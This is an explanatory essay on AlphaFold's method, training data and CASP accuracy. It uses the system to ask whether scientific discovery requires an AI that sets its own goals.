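# AlphaFold protein structure prediction as a test of discovery without self-set goals

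## Why is AlphaFold a test of whether discovery needs self-set goals?

AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its amino acid sequence, the order of the small molecules that form its chain. Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, entered a first version in a prediction contest in 2018 and a redesigned one, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. The name without a number usually means the 2020 system. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

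Some AI researchers expect superhuman intelligence to come only from machines that keep producing new knowledge. In a stronger version of this view, such machines must also set their own goals. AlphaFold seems to have made discoveries without continually producing new knowledge or setting its own goals. People chose its task, collected its training data and defined its measure of success, and the system could not change any of these.

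### From sequence to structure

Proteins carry out most of the chemistry of life. They include the material of muscle, horn and feathers, as well as hormones, antibodies and the enzymes that drive chemical reactions (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence*, 2024). Each starts as a chain of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, which cells link end to end in the order that DNA specifies. Chains range from tens of amino acids to several thousand.

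The chain then twists and folds up. Biologists call the resulting overall arrangement a fold, and many proteins with quite different sequences share the same one. The full structure also gives the position of each atom. Structure matters because it determines what a protein can do. An enzyme works on a particular molecule because a pocket in its surface fits that molecule, and a chemist who knows the pocket's shape can look for a drug to block it. One of the Academy's examples is a bacterial enzyme that causes antibiotic resistance, whose structure may help researchers find ways to prevent it.

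The American scientist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein chemically, let it fold again and found that it took the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the sequence alone governs the structure, which made prediction look possible. Eight years later Cyrus Levinthal pointed out how odd this was. A chain of only 100 amino acids could in theory take at least 10^47 shapes, so a chain that tried them at random would need longer than the age of the universe to find the right one. Real chains take milliseconds. Predicting the final shape, which AlphaFold does, is a separate problem from explaining how the chain gets there.

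Without a reliable method of prediction, biologists had to find structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the oldest technique and still the source of most known structures, a laboratory makes the protein in quantity, purifies it and crystallizes it. It then fires X-rays through the crystal and uses how they scatter to work out the positions of the atoms. Crystallization often holds up the work, because some proteins hardly form crystals at all. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that a single structure took months to years of effort. A well-equipped laboratory can now determine the structure of a small, easy protein in days or weeks, but their estimate describes fairly well how the known structures accumulated.

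### The Protein Data Bank

Those structures are in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a free public archive and the source of AlphaFold's training examples. It opened in 1971 with seven protein structures, according to the journal article *RCSB Protein Data Bank*. *PDB Statistics*, published by the archive's American data centre, RCSB PDB, lists 507 entries at the end of 1990, 13,583 in 2000 and 172,815 in 2020, the year of AlphaFold 2's contest. Better X-ray sources and laboratory methods account for much of the rise, as do rules on depositing data. Crystallographers had guidelines for deposits in force from 1989, and most journals came to refuse a paper on a new structure unless the structure was in the archive.

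In March 2026 the consortium that runs the archive, wwPDB (2026), announced 250,441 entries, and its European partner, PDBe, later counted 260,320. The archive holds fewer distinct proteins than entries, because laboratories often return to the same protein to see it with a different drug attached or with one amino acid changed. RCSB PDB counted 9,492 distinct protein sequences among the 14,006 entries from 2020, treating sequences at least 95% alike as one. Jumper and colleagues estimated that half a century of experiments had yielded structures for about 100,000 different proteins, compared with billions of known sequences.

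A 2017 analysis at Rutgers University estimated that determining the archive's structures again would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact* page now gives more than $20 billion, by multiplying over 200,000 structures by an assumed average of $100,000 each. On the same assumption, the present archive would cost about $26 billion. These totals are only as reliable as the assumed average, which is a round number, but even at half the price AlphaFold's training data would rank among the more expensive datasets in science. The archive grew as thousands of biologists each picked a protein they thought worth the effort, and no one assembled it to train a neural network.

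### A claim and an apparent counterexample

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, meaning that it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by them. They thought training on a fixed dataset, however large, was unlikely to achieve this, because an open-ended system has to keep adapting to what it has already produced. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaFold.

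AlphaFold seems to be a counterexample to the claim that discovery needs self-set goals. Its designers trained it on structures that other people had already determined. It then predicted structures for almost all of the 200 million proteins known to science, about a thousand times as many as crystallographers had determined. It takes minutes to predict a structure that a laboratory often needed years to determine. At $100,000 each, determining 200 million structures by experiment would cost $20 trillion, so nobody would ever have done it.

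Like its outside admirers, researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, call the system superhuman. Hughes and colleagues take their notion of superhuman intelligence from another Google DeepMind paper, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), which grades AI systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces an adapted version of the grid, with AlphaFold in the top row, for systems that outperform all humans. The company's safety researchers went further in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), writing that AlphaFold's intuitive understanding of proteins far exceeds that of any human. They said this in a footnote, as an illustration,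 and offered no measurement of "understanding".

There are still good reasons to hesitate. The 2024 claim is about intelligence that exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, but Morris and colleagues list AlphaFold as narrow and its general equivalent as "not yet achieved". Hughes and colleagues accept that narrow systems can be superhuman. A sceptic can add that AlphaFold may only have filled gaps between structures that people had already worked out at great expense, in which case those people did most of the discovering. The archive may also count as a fixed dataset only if we consider the network alone. It is a snapshot of work by people who had been choosing new problems for fifty years and have continued to do so since.

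### Four properties that can come apart

The question is difficult partly because writers often use words such as "autonomous" or "agentic" for several different properties, four of which need to be distinguished here.

Agency is acting in a real or simulated world over a series of steps, where each action affects what comes next. Choosing one's own goals is separate from agency, because a system can act skilfully towards a goal that somebody else set. Hughes and colleagues care about endless novelty, which is a property of the stream of things a system produces. A system could have it without any goals, as in biological evolution, one of their examples. Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do.

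Existing systems combine these properties in different ways. Apart from AlphaFold, the examples below come from Hughes and colleagues. AlphaGo is DeepMind's program for the board game Go. AdA is an agent that learned to solve a changing set of tasks in a simulated 3D world. Voyager is an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, using a language model to propose what to attempt next.

| System | Acts in a world | Chooses its own goals | Endless novelty | General |
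|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes, on the Go board | No, people set the goal of winning | Yes, for human players | No |
| AdA | Yes | No, the training procedure picks the tasks | For about a month of training | No |
| Voyager | Yes | Yes, within Minecraft | Yes, within Minecraft | No |
| Language model trained once on fixed data, without tools | No | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaFold | No | No | No | No |

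Hughes and colleagues chose AlphaGo as their leading example of an open-ended system because, during training, it kept finding strategies that surprised even players who had studied its earlier ones. Yet its goal never changed. They mention self-set goals only briefly, later in the paper, as a refinement of ordinary reinforcement learning (training by reward). So the claim that superhuman innovation needs self-set goals is stronger than anything they defend, and evidence against it may not refute their own claim.

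AlphaFold lacks all four properties. It takes in a sequence, returns a set of coordinates, and then stops. Its goal came from its designers. It also lacks endless novelty, though this is less obvious because no biologist could remember all 200 million structures, and so they would remain surprising for life. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models are not open-ended because an observer who had fully learned the training data would eventually stop being surprised. The same reasoning applies to a network that maps sequences to shapes by one unchanging procedure.

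Of the four properties, generality is the only one for which a plain "no" may be too crude. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) objected to classifying systems as either narrow or general and proposed five levels of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions. AlphaFold would rank near the bottom of any such scale.

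AlphaFold is a useful test because it lacks agency, self-set goals, endless novelty and breadth. If even one of its results counts as a superhuman discovery, then such a discovery requires none of these four properties. Even so, a long run of discoveries across many fields might require some of them. The people around AlphaFold, who had all four, may also have supplied what it lacked.

### Five questions

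The result of the test therefore depends on whether AlphaFold's results count as discoveries, and on how much of the credit belongs to the system. The next five questions cover these two issues.

A predicted structure adds little that is new if the archive already holds the structure of a closely related protein. Biologists were making such predictions long before AlphaFold through homology modelling, which adjusts a known structure to fit a similar sequence. PDB-101's teaching resource *Exploring Structural Biology with Computed Structure Models (CSMs)* describes AlphaFold 2 as an expansion of that approach to a large database of known structures. Jumper and colleagues make the bolder claim that AlphaFold is accurate at the level of single atoms even where no similar structure is known. Interpolation is a fair description of predictions based on a similar structure but a doubtful one of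 predictions made without it, so it matters a good deal which kind is more common.

Novel predictions are useless if they are wrong, so the test also depends on whether AlphaFold's are correct. A predicted structure is a hypothesis until somebody checks it. AlphaFold's predictions can be checked unusually well, because experiments can test them atom by atom and blind tests compare them with structures that the predictors have not seen.

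Whether AlphaFold exceeds human ability depends on the comparison. No biologist can look at a sequence of 300 amino acids and write down the coordinates, so a program that can do this at all outperforms every unaided human. A harder comparison is with a person who has a crystal and an X-ray source. AlphaFold is much faster than that person and produces far more structures, but whether it is more accurate is a separate question. A claim that AlphaFold is "superhuman" should therefore specify which comparison and which measure it refers to.

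Another question is whether an answer without an explanation counts as a discovery. Many scientists would say that it does, if it is new and true, but would still want the explanation. PDB-101 contrasts methods that learn from known structures with methods that simulate folding from the laws of physics and so far work mostly for small proteins. A successful simulation would show how the chain reaches its final shape, which would help with Levinthal's puzzle. A network that predicts the right final shape might contain a theory of folding that nobody has yet extracted, or it might contain no such theory. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) reported that AlphaFold had raised deep questions about why people do science at all.

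The last issue is who chose the question. Hassabis, whose team had just beaten a champion at Go, was looking for more important problems and picked protein structure prediction. But Anfinsen's work had put it on the agenda half a century earlier, and the organisers of the prediction contest had already turned it into a task with a score. The argument about self-set goals ultimately depends on how much of a discovery lies in seeing that a question is worth asking and putting it into a form that a machine can work on.

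## How does AlphaFold turn a sequence into a structure, and who set its goal?

To predict a protein's structure, AlphaFold 2 needs both the protein's sequence and databases of related proteins, because differences among the relatives give clues about which parts of the chain touch. In the method Jumper and colleagues described in their 2021 paper, a search finds the relatives, a large neural network compares them, and a smaller one places the atoms. DeepMind's staff set all the goals. One training step looks like an exception, because the network learned from its own predictions.

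### Clues from related proteins

The search uses programs that biologists already used to compare the new sequence with several public databases and with one that DeepMind had custom-made, the Big Fantastic Database, which sorts 2.2 billion protein sequences into 66 million families. Many of these sequences come from metagenomics, in which scientists sequence all the DNA in a sample of soil or seawater without first identifying the organisms. The search produces a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a grid with one protein in each row and one position of the chain in each column. A separate search checks the PDB for known structures of related proteins, which the network can use as templates.

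An invented example shows why the alignment helps. Six species have versions of the same short protein, and each letter stands for one amino acid.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | A | **K** | L | S | V | **E** | T |
| B | G | A | **K** | L | T | V | **E** | T |
| C | G | S | **E** | L | S | V | **K** | T |
| D | G | A | **E** | I | S | V | **K** | T |
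| E | G | S | **K** | L | S | I | **E** | T |
| F | G | A | **E** | L | T | V | **K** | S |

Positions 3 and 7 change together. When one has K (lysine, positively charged), the other has E (glutamate, negatively charged). Opposite charges attract, so the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. A mutation at only one of them would put two like charges side by side and strain the structure, and natural selection would favour a second mutation that restored the opposite charges. Biologists call this coevolution. Four positions is about one turn of a helix, so a contact here would suggest that this stretch of the chain coils. The same pattern between positions 20 and 170 would be more informative, because it would show that two distant parts of the chain fold back onto each other.

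Mutual information is one way to put a number on the link. For two positions with amino acids $a$ and $b$ it is

$$I = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

where $p$ is the share of sequences with that amino acid or that pair. Positions 3 and 7 have K–E in half the rows and E–K in the other half, which gives 1 bit, the most that two such positions can share. Positions 3 and 5 give zero, since knowing one is no help in guessing the other.

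Six sequences are far too few in practice. If K and E were equally likely at both positions, the two positions would match this pattern perfectly by chance once in 64 times. A protein of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs of positions, so if all positions varied like this, about 700 pairs would match by chance. Shared ancestry can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If species C, D and F inherited both changes from one ancestor, the table records only one event. A deeper alignment with more distant relatives reduces both problems.

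Biologists had used coevolution for years before AlphaFold 2. Homology modelling also starts from an alignment but does not use these paired changes, according to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*. The first AlphaFold used them. Senior and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the chain step by step until it fitted those distances. Methods of that generation first reduced the alignment to summary statistics, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains, and the distances they predicted could contradict one another. AlphaFold 2 takes the alignment itself as input and outputs coordinates.

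### From the alignment to coordinates

The network turns the alignment into a table called the MSA representation, with a list of numbers in each cell. A second table, the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of positions and comes to encode how the two lie relative to each other. Ahn and Kim's lecture notes, *AlphaFold* (2026), give the usual sizes as 256 numbers per cell in the MSA table and 128 in the pair table. A stack of 48 processing blocks, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, updates both tables repeatedly.

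Information passes from the alignment to the pairs through an operation called the outer product mean:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{seq}}}\sum_{s} m_{si} \otimes m_{sj}$$

Here $m_{si}$ is the list of numbers for sequence $s$ at position $i$, $z_{ij}$ is the cell for positions $i$ and $j$, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. If each list only recorded which amino acid was present, the result for positions 3 and 7 above would be a table of how often each pair of amino acids occurs, with one half for K–E, one half for E–K and zero elsewhere. The real lists hold learned features, so the network can capture subtler patterns than pair counts. The pair table in turn influences how strongly the positions within a sequence affect one another through attention, an operation that mixes information from different places according to learned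 weights.

The Evoformer's most distinctive feature is its triangle updates. Suppose positions 10 and 50 are 6 ångströms apart (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide), and so are positions 50 and 90. Then positions 10 and 90 can be at most 12 Å apart. A table of separate guesses about pairs could easily break this rule, and no real object could then match it. The network therefore updates each pair using every possible third position $k$:

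$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \sum_k a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are learned transformations of the pair table and $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers. A companion update runs along the triangle's edges in the opposite direction, and two more use attention. None of them forces the distances to obey the rule. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper for the journal, made much of this in his blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021). Other groups, his own included, had tried to impose such constraints mathematically, whereas DeepMind built routes along which the relevant pairs could exchange information and let training do the rest.

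The structure module then turns the tables into a shape. It treats each residue (an amino acid within the chain) as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way. Over eight rounds the module moves and turns each one, and small extra networks set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids. The module ignores the bonds between neighbouring residues during these rounds, so it can move all parts of the protein at once, but it often breaks those bonds. A conventional physics program repairs them afterwards, though this does not make the prediction more accurate by the usual measures.

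In each round, invariant point attention sets how much residue $i$ takes from residue $j$. In simplified form the score is

$$a_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + b_{ij} - \frac{w}{2}\sum_p \left\| T_i\,\vec{q}_{ip} - T_j\,\vec{k}_{jp} \right\|^2$$

The first term compares learned features of the two residues, and $b_{ij}$ comes from the pair table. For the last term, each residue produces several points in space relative to its own frame $T$, and the score falls as the points from $i$ and $j$ get further apart. Turning or shifting the whole protein doesn't change these distances, so it doesn't change the score.

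Finally, AlphaFold feeds its output back in as an extra input and runs the whole network again, up to three more times, a process DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the prediction develops, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks, which gave them 192 intermediate structures over four passes. For LmrP, a protein of 408 residues, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly its full depth. The resulting videos show successive revisions of a prediction. They look like a protein folding, but nothing in the training tied them to the path that a real chain takes.

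### The score that AlphaFold trains on

A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. AlphaFold 2's main loss is the frame-aligned point error (FAPE), which DeepMind invented for the purpose. For the backbone of a chain with $N$ residues, it is

$$L_{\text{FAPE}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \min\!\left(\left\|\hat{T}_i^{-1}\hat{x}_j - T_i^{-1}x_j\right\|,\; 10\ \text{Å}\right)$$

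$T_i$ is the true frame of residue $i$, $x_j$ is the true position of residue $j$, and hats mark the predicted versions. The expression $T_i^{-1}x_j$ gives the position of $j$ measured from $i$, along $i$'s own axes. To compute the loss, one lines up the predicted and true structures on a single residue, measures how far every other residue is from its true position, repeats this for every residue, and averages the errors. The full version does the same for all atoms except hydrogen.

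FAPE aligns the predicted and true structures on residues throughout the protein, so whatever is correct within a badly placed section still counts toward the score. If the structures were superimposed only once and the errors averaged, that section could spoil the score of a protein that is otherwise right. The 10 Å cap limits how much any one error can count. FAPE also penalizes mirror images, which have all the right distances but the wrong handedness.

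AlphaFold's loss also has a weakness, which Wu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived from its formula in *FAFE*. When the network docks two chains with one of them turned more than 90 degrees from its correct orientation, the training signal to turn it back weakens, and it vanishes as the error approaches 180 degrees. Training then concentrates on easier cases. They designed a replacement loss and trained AlphaFold 2 further on it, which raised the share of antibody–antigen pairs it predicted correctly to 52.3%, almost three times the original rate. People had to find the flaw and change the loss, because AlphaFold's training only lowers the loss it has and could not have replaced it.

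Several smaller losses supplement FAPE. One trains the network to predict which range the distance between each pair of residues falls into. Another trains it to fill in amino acids that the training program has hidden in the alignment, much as a language model fills in missing words, which teaches it how positions vary together. DeepMind added a penalty for impossible bonds in the last phase of training, so the objective changed once during training, on a schedule the designers set.

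Another of these losses produces pLDDT, AlphaFold's estimate of its own accuracy. The true structure is known during training, so the program can score from 0 to 100 how well the distances around each residue match the experiment. A small network learns to predict which band of that scale each residue falls into. Jumper and colleagues checked the estimates on 10,795 chains newer than the training data and found that a chain's average pLDDT tracked its true score almost one for one, with a correlation of 0.76, though the estimate for an individual chain can still be well off. DeepMind advises users not to interpret regions below 50, except as a sign that the chain may have no fixed shape there (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale*, 2021). A second estimate, predicted aligned error, indicates how far to trust the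 relative placement of two parts of a protein.

All these scores measure agreement with structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB). Jumper and colleagues wrote that the network learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the PDB, which may differ from the one a protein has in a living cell. The biologists who decided which proteins to study, and under what conditions, therefore helped define what counts as a right answer.

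### Learning from its own predictions

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018. The archive then held about 140,000 structures, as Jumper recalled in an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026). DeepMind never released its training set, so the exact number of chains is not public. OpenFold, an open reimplementation with a later cut-off, used about 132,000 distinct chains, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*.

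The archive holds many structures of the same proteins, so the designers grouped chains that were at least 40% identical and sampled each member of a large group less often. To save memory, they cut the chains into pieces of 256 residues, later 384, though the network can handle proteins of more than 2,000 residues. The main training run took about a week on 128 of Google's specialized processor cores, and the final phase took four more days.

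Far more protein sequences are known than structures, so DeepMind used self-distillation to learn from sequences too. The team first trained a network on the PDB alone and ran it on 355,993 sequences, most of which probably had no known structure. They kept the high-confidence predictions and treated them as correct. Then they trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network would have learned little by copying the old one's predictions, so the team made its task harder. The old network had used full alignments, but the new one had to predict the same structures from a random part of each alignment and a cropped chain.

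Jumper and colleagues reported a considerable gain in accuracy. The OpenFold project repeated the procedure with 270,000 sequences. On 90 targets from the 2022 contest, its network had an average GDT score of 73.8, compared with 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 (*OpenProteinSet*). GDT measures how much of a chain is close to its correct position, on a scale from 0 to 100. The result is only a partial check on the method, because the project saved money by using DeepMind's finished network to produce the predictions for the 270,000 sequences.

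There is some case that AlphaFold set its own tasks here. Three-quarters of the examples in the final training had answers that no laboratory had measured, and the network's own confidence determined which of them it learned from. AlphaGo's successors improved in a somewhat similar way, by playing against themselves.

But people still decided what the network would predict. DeepMind picked the database of sequences, the confidence filter, the 75% share and the number of rounds (one). The loss was the same as before, and the new network had no way to choose which proteins to work on or to set a goal other than predicting structures. AlphaFold also did not depend on this step, since Jumper and colleagues found that training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy.

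### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues retrained the network with parts removed, a procedure called ablation, to see what each component contributed. They tested the retrained networks on 87 contest targets and on 2,261 newer protein chains with little resemblance to any known structure. Many components mattered, and no single one explained most of the success.

Invariant point attention is the best example. Many researchers thought it was the key to AlphaFold 2's success because it builds the symmetries of space into the network. In *Nobel Laureate John Jumper*, a talk to startup founders, Jumper said it accounted for two or three of the roughly 30 GDT points by which AlphaFold 2 beat its predecessor. AlQuraishi was shocked by how little accuracy fell when it was removed. But he noticed that removing recycling as well caused a large drop, which suggests that each can partly compensate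 for the other in refining the structure. The effect of recycling alone is less clear. Jumper and colleagues say it markedly improves accuracy, while AlQuraishi read their chart as showing almost no loss without it.

Accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and adding sequences beyond about 100 improves it little. These counts give less weight to near-identical sequences, for the reason shown by the example of shared ancestry. When the team left out the Big Fantastic Database, the average score on the contest targets fell by 0.4 GDT points. Leaving out MGnify, another large metagenomic collection, lowered it by 0.7, but leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points, presumably because those proteins had almost no related sequences left. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the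 network needs the alignment to find the rough shape but can then refine that shape largely without it. Training the network to fill in hidden amino acids helps most when the alignment has few sequences, though AlQuraishi pointed out that the benefit disappears when there is only one.

Another experiment tested the design as a whole. AlQuraishi's laboratory trained the AlphaFold 2 architecture on 1% of the available structures, and by Jumper's account it was at least as accurate as the first AlphaFold. He concluded that his team's ideas were worth a hundredfold increase in data. In his *Acceptance speech* (2023) for an earlier prize, he had attributed the same factor to building "our intuitions on protein biology" into the network. The comparison applies only at the first AlphaFold's level of accuracy. It also covers only structures, since the small training set still came with alignments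 drawn from huge sequence databases. Still, it is strong evidence that the designers built much knowledge of proteins into AlphaFold 2 before training.

### Who decided what

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis listed his criteria for choosing problems: a vast space of possible answers, a clear measure to optimize, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. Protein structure met all of these, thanks largely to other people. John Moult, who co-founded the CASP contest, gave a similar account in 2026. He told Mary Randolph, for *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that the company had picked a problem where it could test its success "in a clean way" and "not only show the world but genuinely show themselves". DeepMind also chose the accuracy threshold, an average error below 1 Å, which Hassabis said was what experimenters needed.

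The first AlphaFold won its contest in 2018. "We had the best system in the world at the time," Jumper told the BBVA Frontiers of Knowledge Awards, but it was still far from useful to experimenters. The slides of his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), describe how the team then tried for a time to predict structures without any evolutionary information. They wanted to learn how to build physics into a network, and the restriction also forced them to throw away systems they had tuned for months or years. Others have since tried to do without alignments, including Apple with its simpler model SimpleFold, which *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* describes.

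Around October 2018 the team fed the first AlphaFold's predicted distances into their new structure module. The hybrid scored about 2 GDT points below the published system, but it convinced them that one network could turn a sequence into coordinates. They then started again on evolutionary data, training the network to fill in hidden amino acids and using attention along the rows and columns of the alignment. This beat their earlier work almost immediately. According to a later slide, all of the parts mattered.

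Most of the ideas the team tried failed. Jumper told Machine Learning Street Talk that someone in machine learning who is wrong nine times out of ten is doing very well, and he told the startup founders that the computing went mainly to ideas that did not work. AlQuraishi guessed that academic groups would have needed at least another five or six years to achieve the same result.

| Decision | Who made it | What was left to the network |
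|---|---|---|
| The problem | Biologists since Anfinsen, then Hassabis | Nothing |
| The test of success | CASP's organisers, with DeepMind's 1 Å threshold | Nothing |
| The training losses | DeepMind | Nothing |
| The experimental structures | Thousands of biologists, with DeepMind's cut-off date | Nothing |
| The extra sequences | DeepMind | Predicting their structures, with confidence scores for the filter |
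| The architecture | DeepMind, by trial and error | The values of the weights |
| The final prediction | DeepMind's rule of taking the most confident of five networks | The predictions and their scores |

The hybrid of October 2018 is the part of this history that is hardest to reconcile with the view that a fixed objective is enough. A program that kept only changes that raised the score would have discarded it. The team kept it because they had set themselves an intermediate goal, a network that produced coordinates directly, and judged the hybrid by that. The score mattered too, because they soon saw from it that they had been right. This does not prove that such a search needs goals of its own. Evolutionary algorithms can keep weaker candidates in case they lead to better ones, following a rule that somebody wrote in advance. But AlphaFold 2's design came from people who changed their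 goals several times as they worked.

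## How accurate is it, and in what sense is it superhuman?

On a typical single protein, AlphaFold 2 places the backbone, the part of the chain that all amino acids share, to within about the width of an atom. No other program came close to that in 2020, but a good crystal structure is more accurate. Whether AlphaFold looks superhuman therefore depends on the comparison. Most of the evidence comes from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which tests predictions on unpublished structures.

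### How CASP works

CASP has taken place every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just determined or soon will. They release only the sequences, and groups typically get three weeks to return their predictions. For the 2018 round, according to *Target highlights in CASP13*, 36 laboratories in 14 countries offered 75 proteins and complexes. The organisers dropped eight because their structures were not ready in time or information about them came out early.

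A group can submit five structures for each target, with the one it trusts most listed first. Some groups enter as servers, programs that run without human help, and others as human experts, who can use any software and background knowledge. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Under the rules of CASP (2026), assessors cannot compete in the part they judge, and competitors must not contact them directly.

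This design prevents a system from having seen the answers during training, a common problem with AI benchmarks. A target may still resemble a known structure, but *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* notes that a new PDB structure picked at random would usually be easier to predict than a CASP target.

### The GDT_TS score

CASP's main measure is GDT_TS, the global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the experimental one and measures how far each residue's central carbon atom is from its true position. The score is

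$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

where $P_d$ is the percentage of residues within $d$ ångströms of the right place. Here is an invented chain of ten residues:

| Residue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (Å) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

Four residues are within 1 Å, six within 2 Å, eight within 4 Å and nine within 8 Å. The score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 90) / 4 = 67.5. In practice the program may shift the chain to find the best fit for each cutoff, but this example uses the same position for all four.

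An older measure, the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), is the square root of the average squared error, which is 4.3 Å for this chain. If the loose end at residue 10 were 40 Å out of place instead of 11, the RMSD would triple to 12.9 Å, while GDT_TS would stay at 67.5. GDT_TS is therefore better at showing how much of a structure is right, but it ignores small errors, such as one of 0.9 Å. To separate very good predictions, assessors use GDT_HA, which has cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å and would give this chain 47.5. CASP's organisers informally treat a GDT_TS of about 90 as competitive with experiment.

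### From 2018 to the plateau

According to the Royal Swedish Academy, the best predictions in CASP scored about 40 before 2018, and the first AlphaFold raised this to almost 60. These scores are for the hardest targets, those with no recognisable relative of known structure. CASP usually scores each domain, a section of a chain that folds as a unit, separately. Senior and colleagues reported that the first AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of 43 domains in this hardest category, compared with 14 for the next best group.

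DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2 in the 2020 contest, CASP14. The average over 96 targets was lower, about 88 according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, because a few poor predictions pull an average down. Jumper and colleagues reported a median backbone error of 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method, measured as RMSD after leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of each domain. For all atoms, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

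CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which show how many standard deviations a prediction is above the average for that target. AlphaFold 2's z-scores totaled 244.0, and those of the runner-up, David Baker's group, totaled 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Baker later received the other half of the 2024 Nobel Prize for designing new proteins. The assessors judged about two-thirds of the single-protein predictions competitive with experiment. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who served on the assessment team, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

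Outside the contest, the error is somewhat larger. Jumper and colleagues found a median error of 1.46 Å on 3,144 chains that were newer than the training data and had no close relative in it. They scored whole chains here, so a wrong angle between two correctly predicted domains added to the error.

After DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, other groups built on it, including all the winners in 2022. By CASP16 in 2024, most entrants used AlphaFold 2 and nearly half used its successor, AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind had just released as a web server. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who assessed the single-protein category, concluded in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* that the field had nearly solved the prediction of single-domain folds, because at least one group predicted the right fold for every target. For one fragment of a bird virus's protein, though, only a few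 groups did. The laboratory had cut the protein in an unnatural place, and the loose end seems to have folded back and joined a sheet. Most programs predicted a helix sticking out, as if the rest of the protein were still there.

The official table for 2024, CASP's *groups analysis*, shows how closely the leaders were bunched:

| Entry | Rank | Average GDT_TS | Domains predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
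| Yang-Server | 1 | 87.6 | 84 |
| Yang (human experts) | 2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| AlphaFold 3 server | 26 | 86.3 | 83 |
| ColabFold baseline, which runs AlphaFold 2 | 42 | 84.0 | 69 |

The ColabFold figure covers fewer domains, so it is only roughly comparable. The top score is no higher than AlphaFold 2's average four years earlier, but this is weak evidence of a standstill because the targets were different. Many of the 2024 targets came from complexes, where a protein's shape can depend on its partners. Yuan and colleagues call the progress since 2022 "subtle", and CASP now describes a plateau. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, see barely any room for improvement in predicting the backbones of single proteins.

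There is more room for improvement in the details. Yuan and colleagues found that programs tend to straighten bent helices and to impose regular structure on flexible stretches, possibly because the training data contain mostly ordered proteins. Groups were also poor at picking the best of their own predictions. Some of the remaining disagreement between predictions and experiments may come from experimental errors, since predictions matched experimental structures less well when those structures had implausible geometry.

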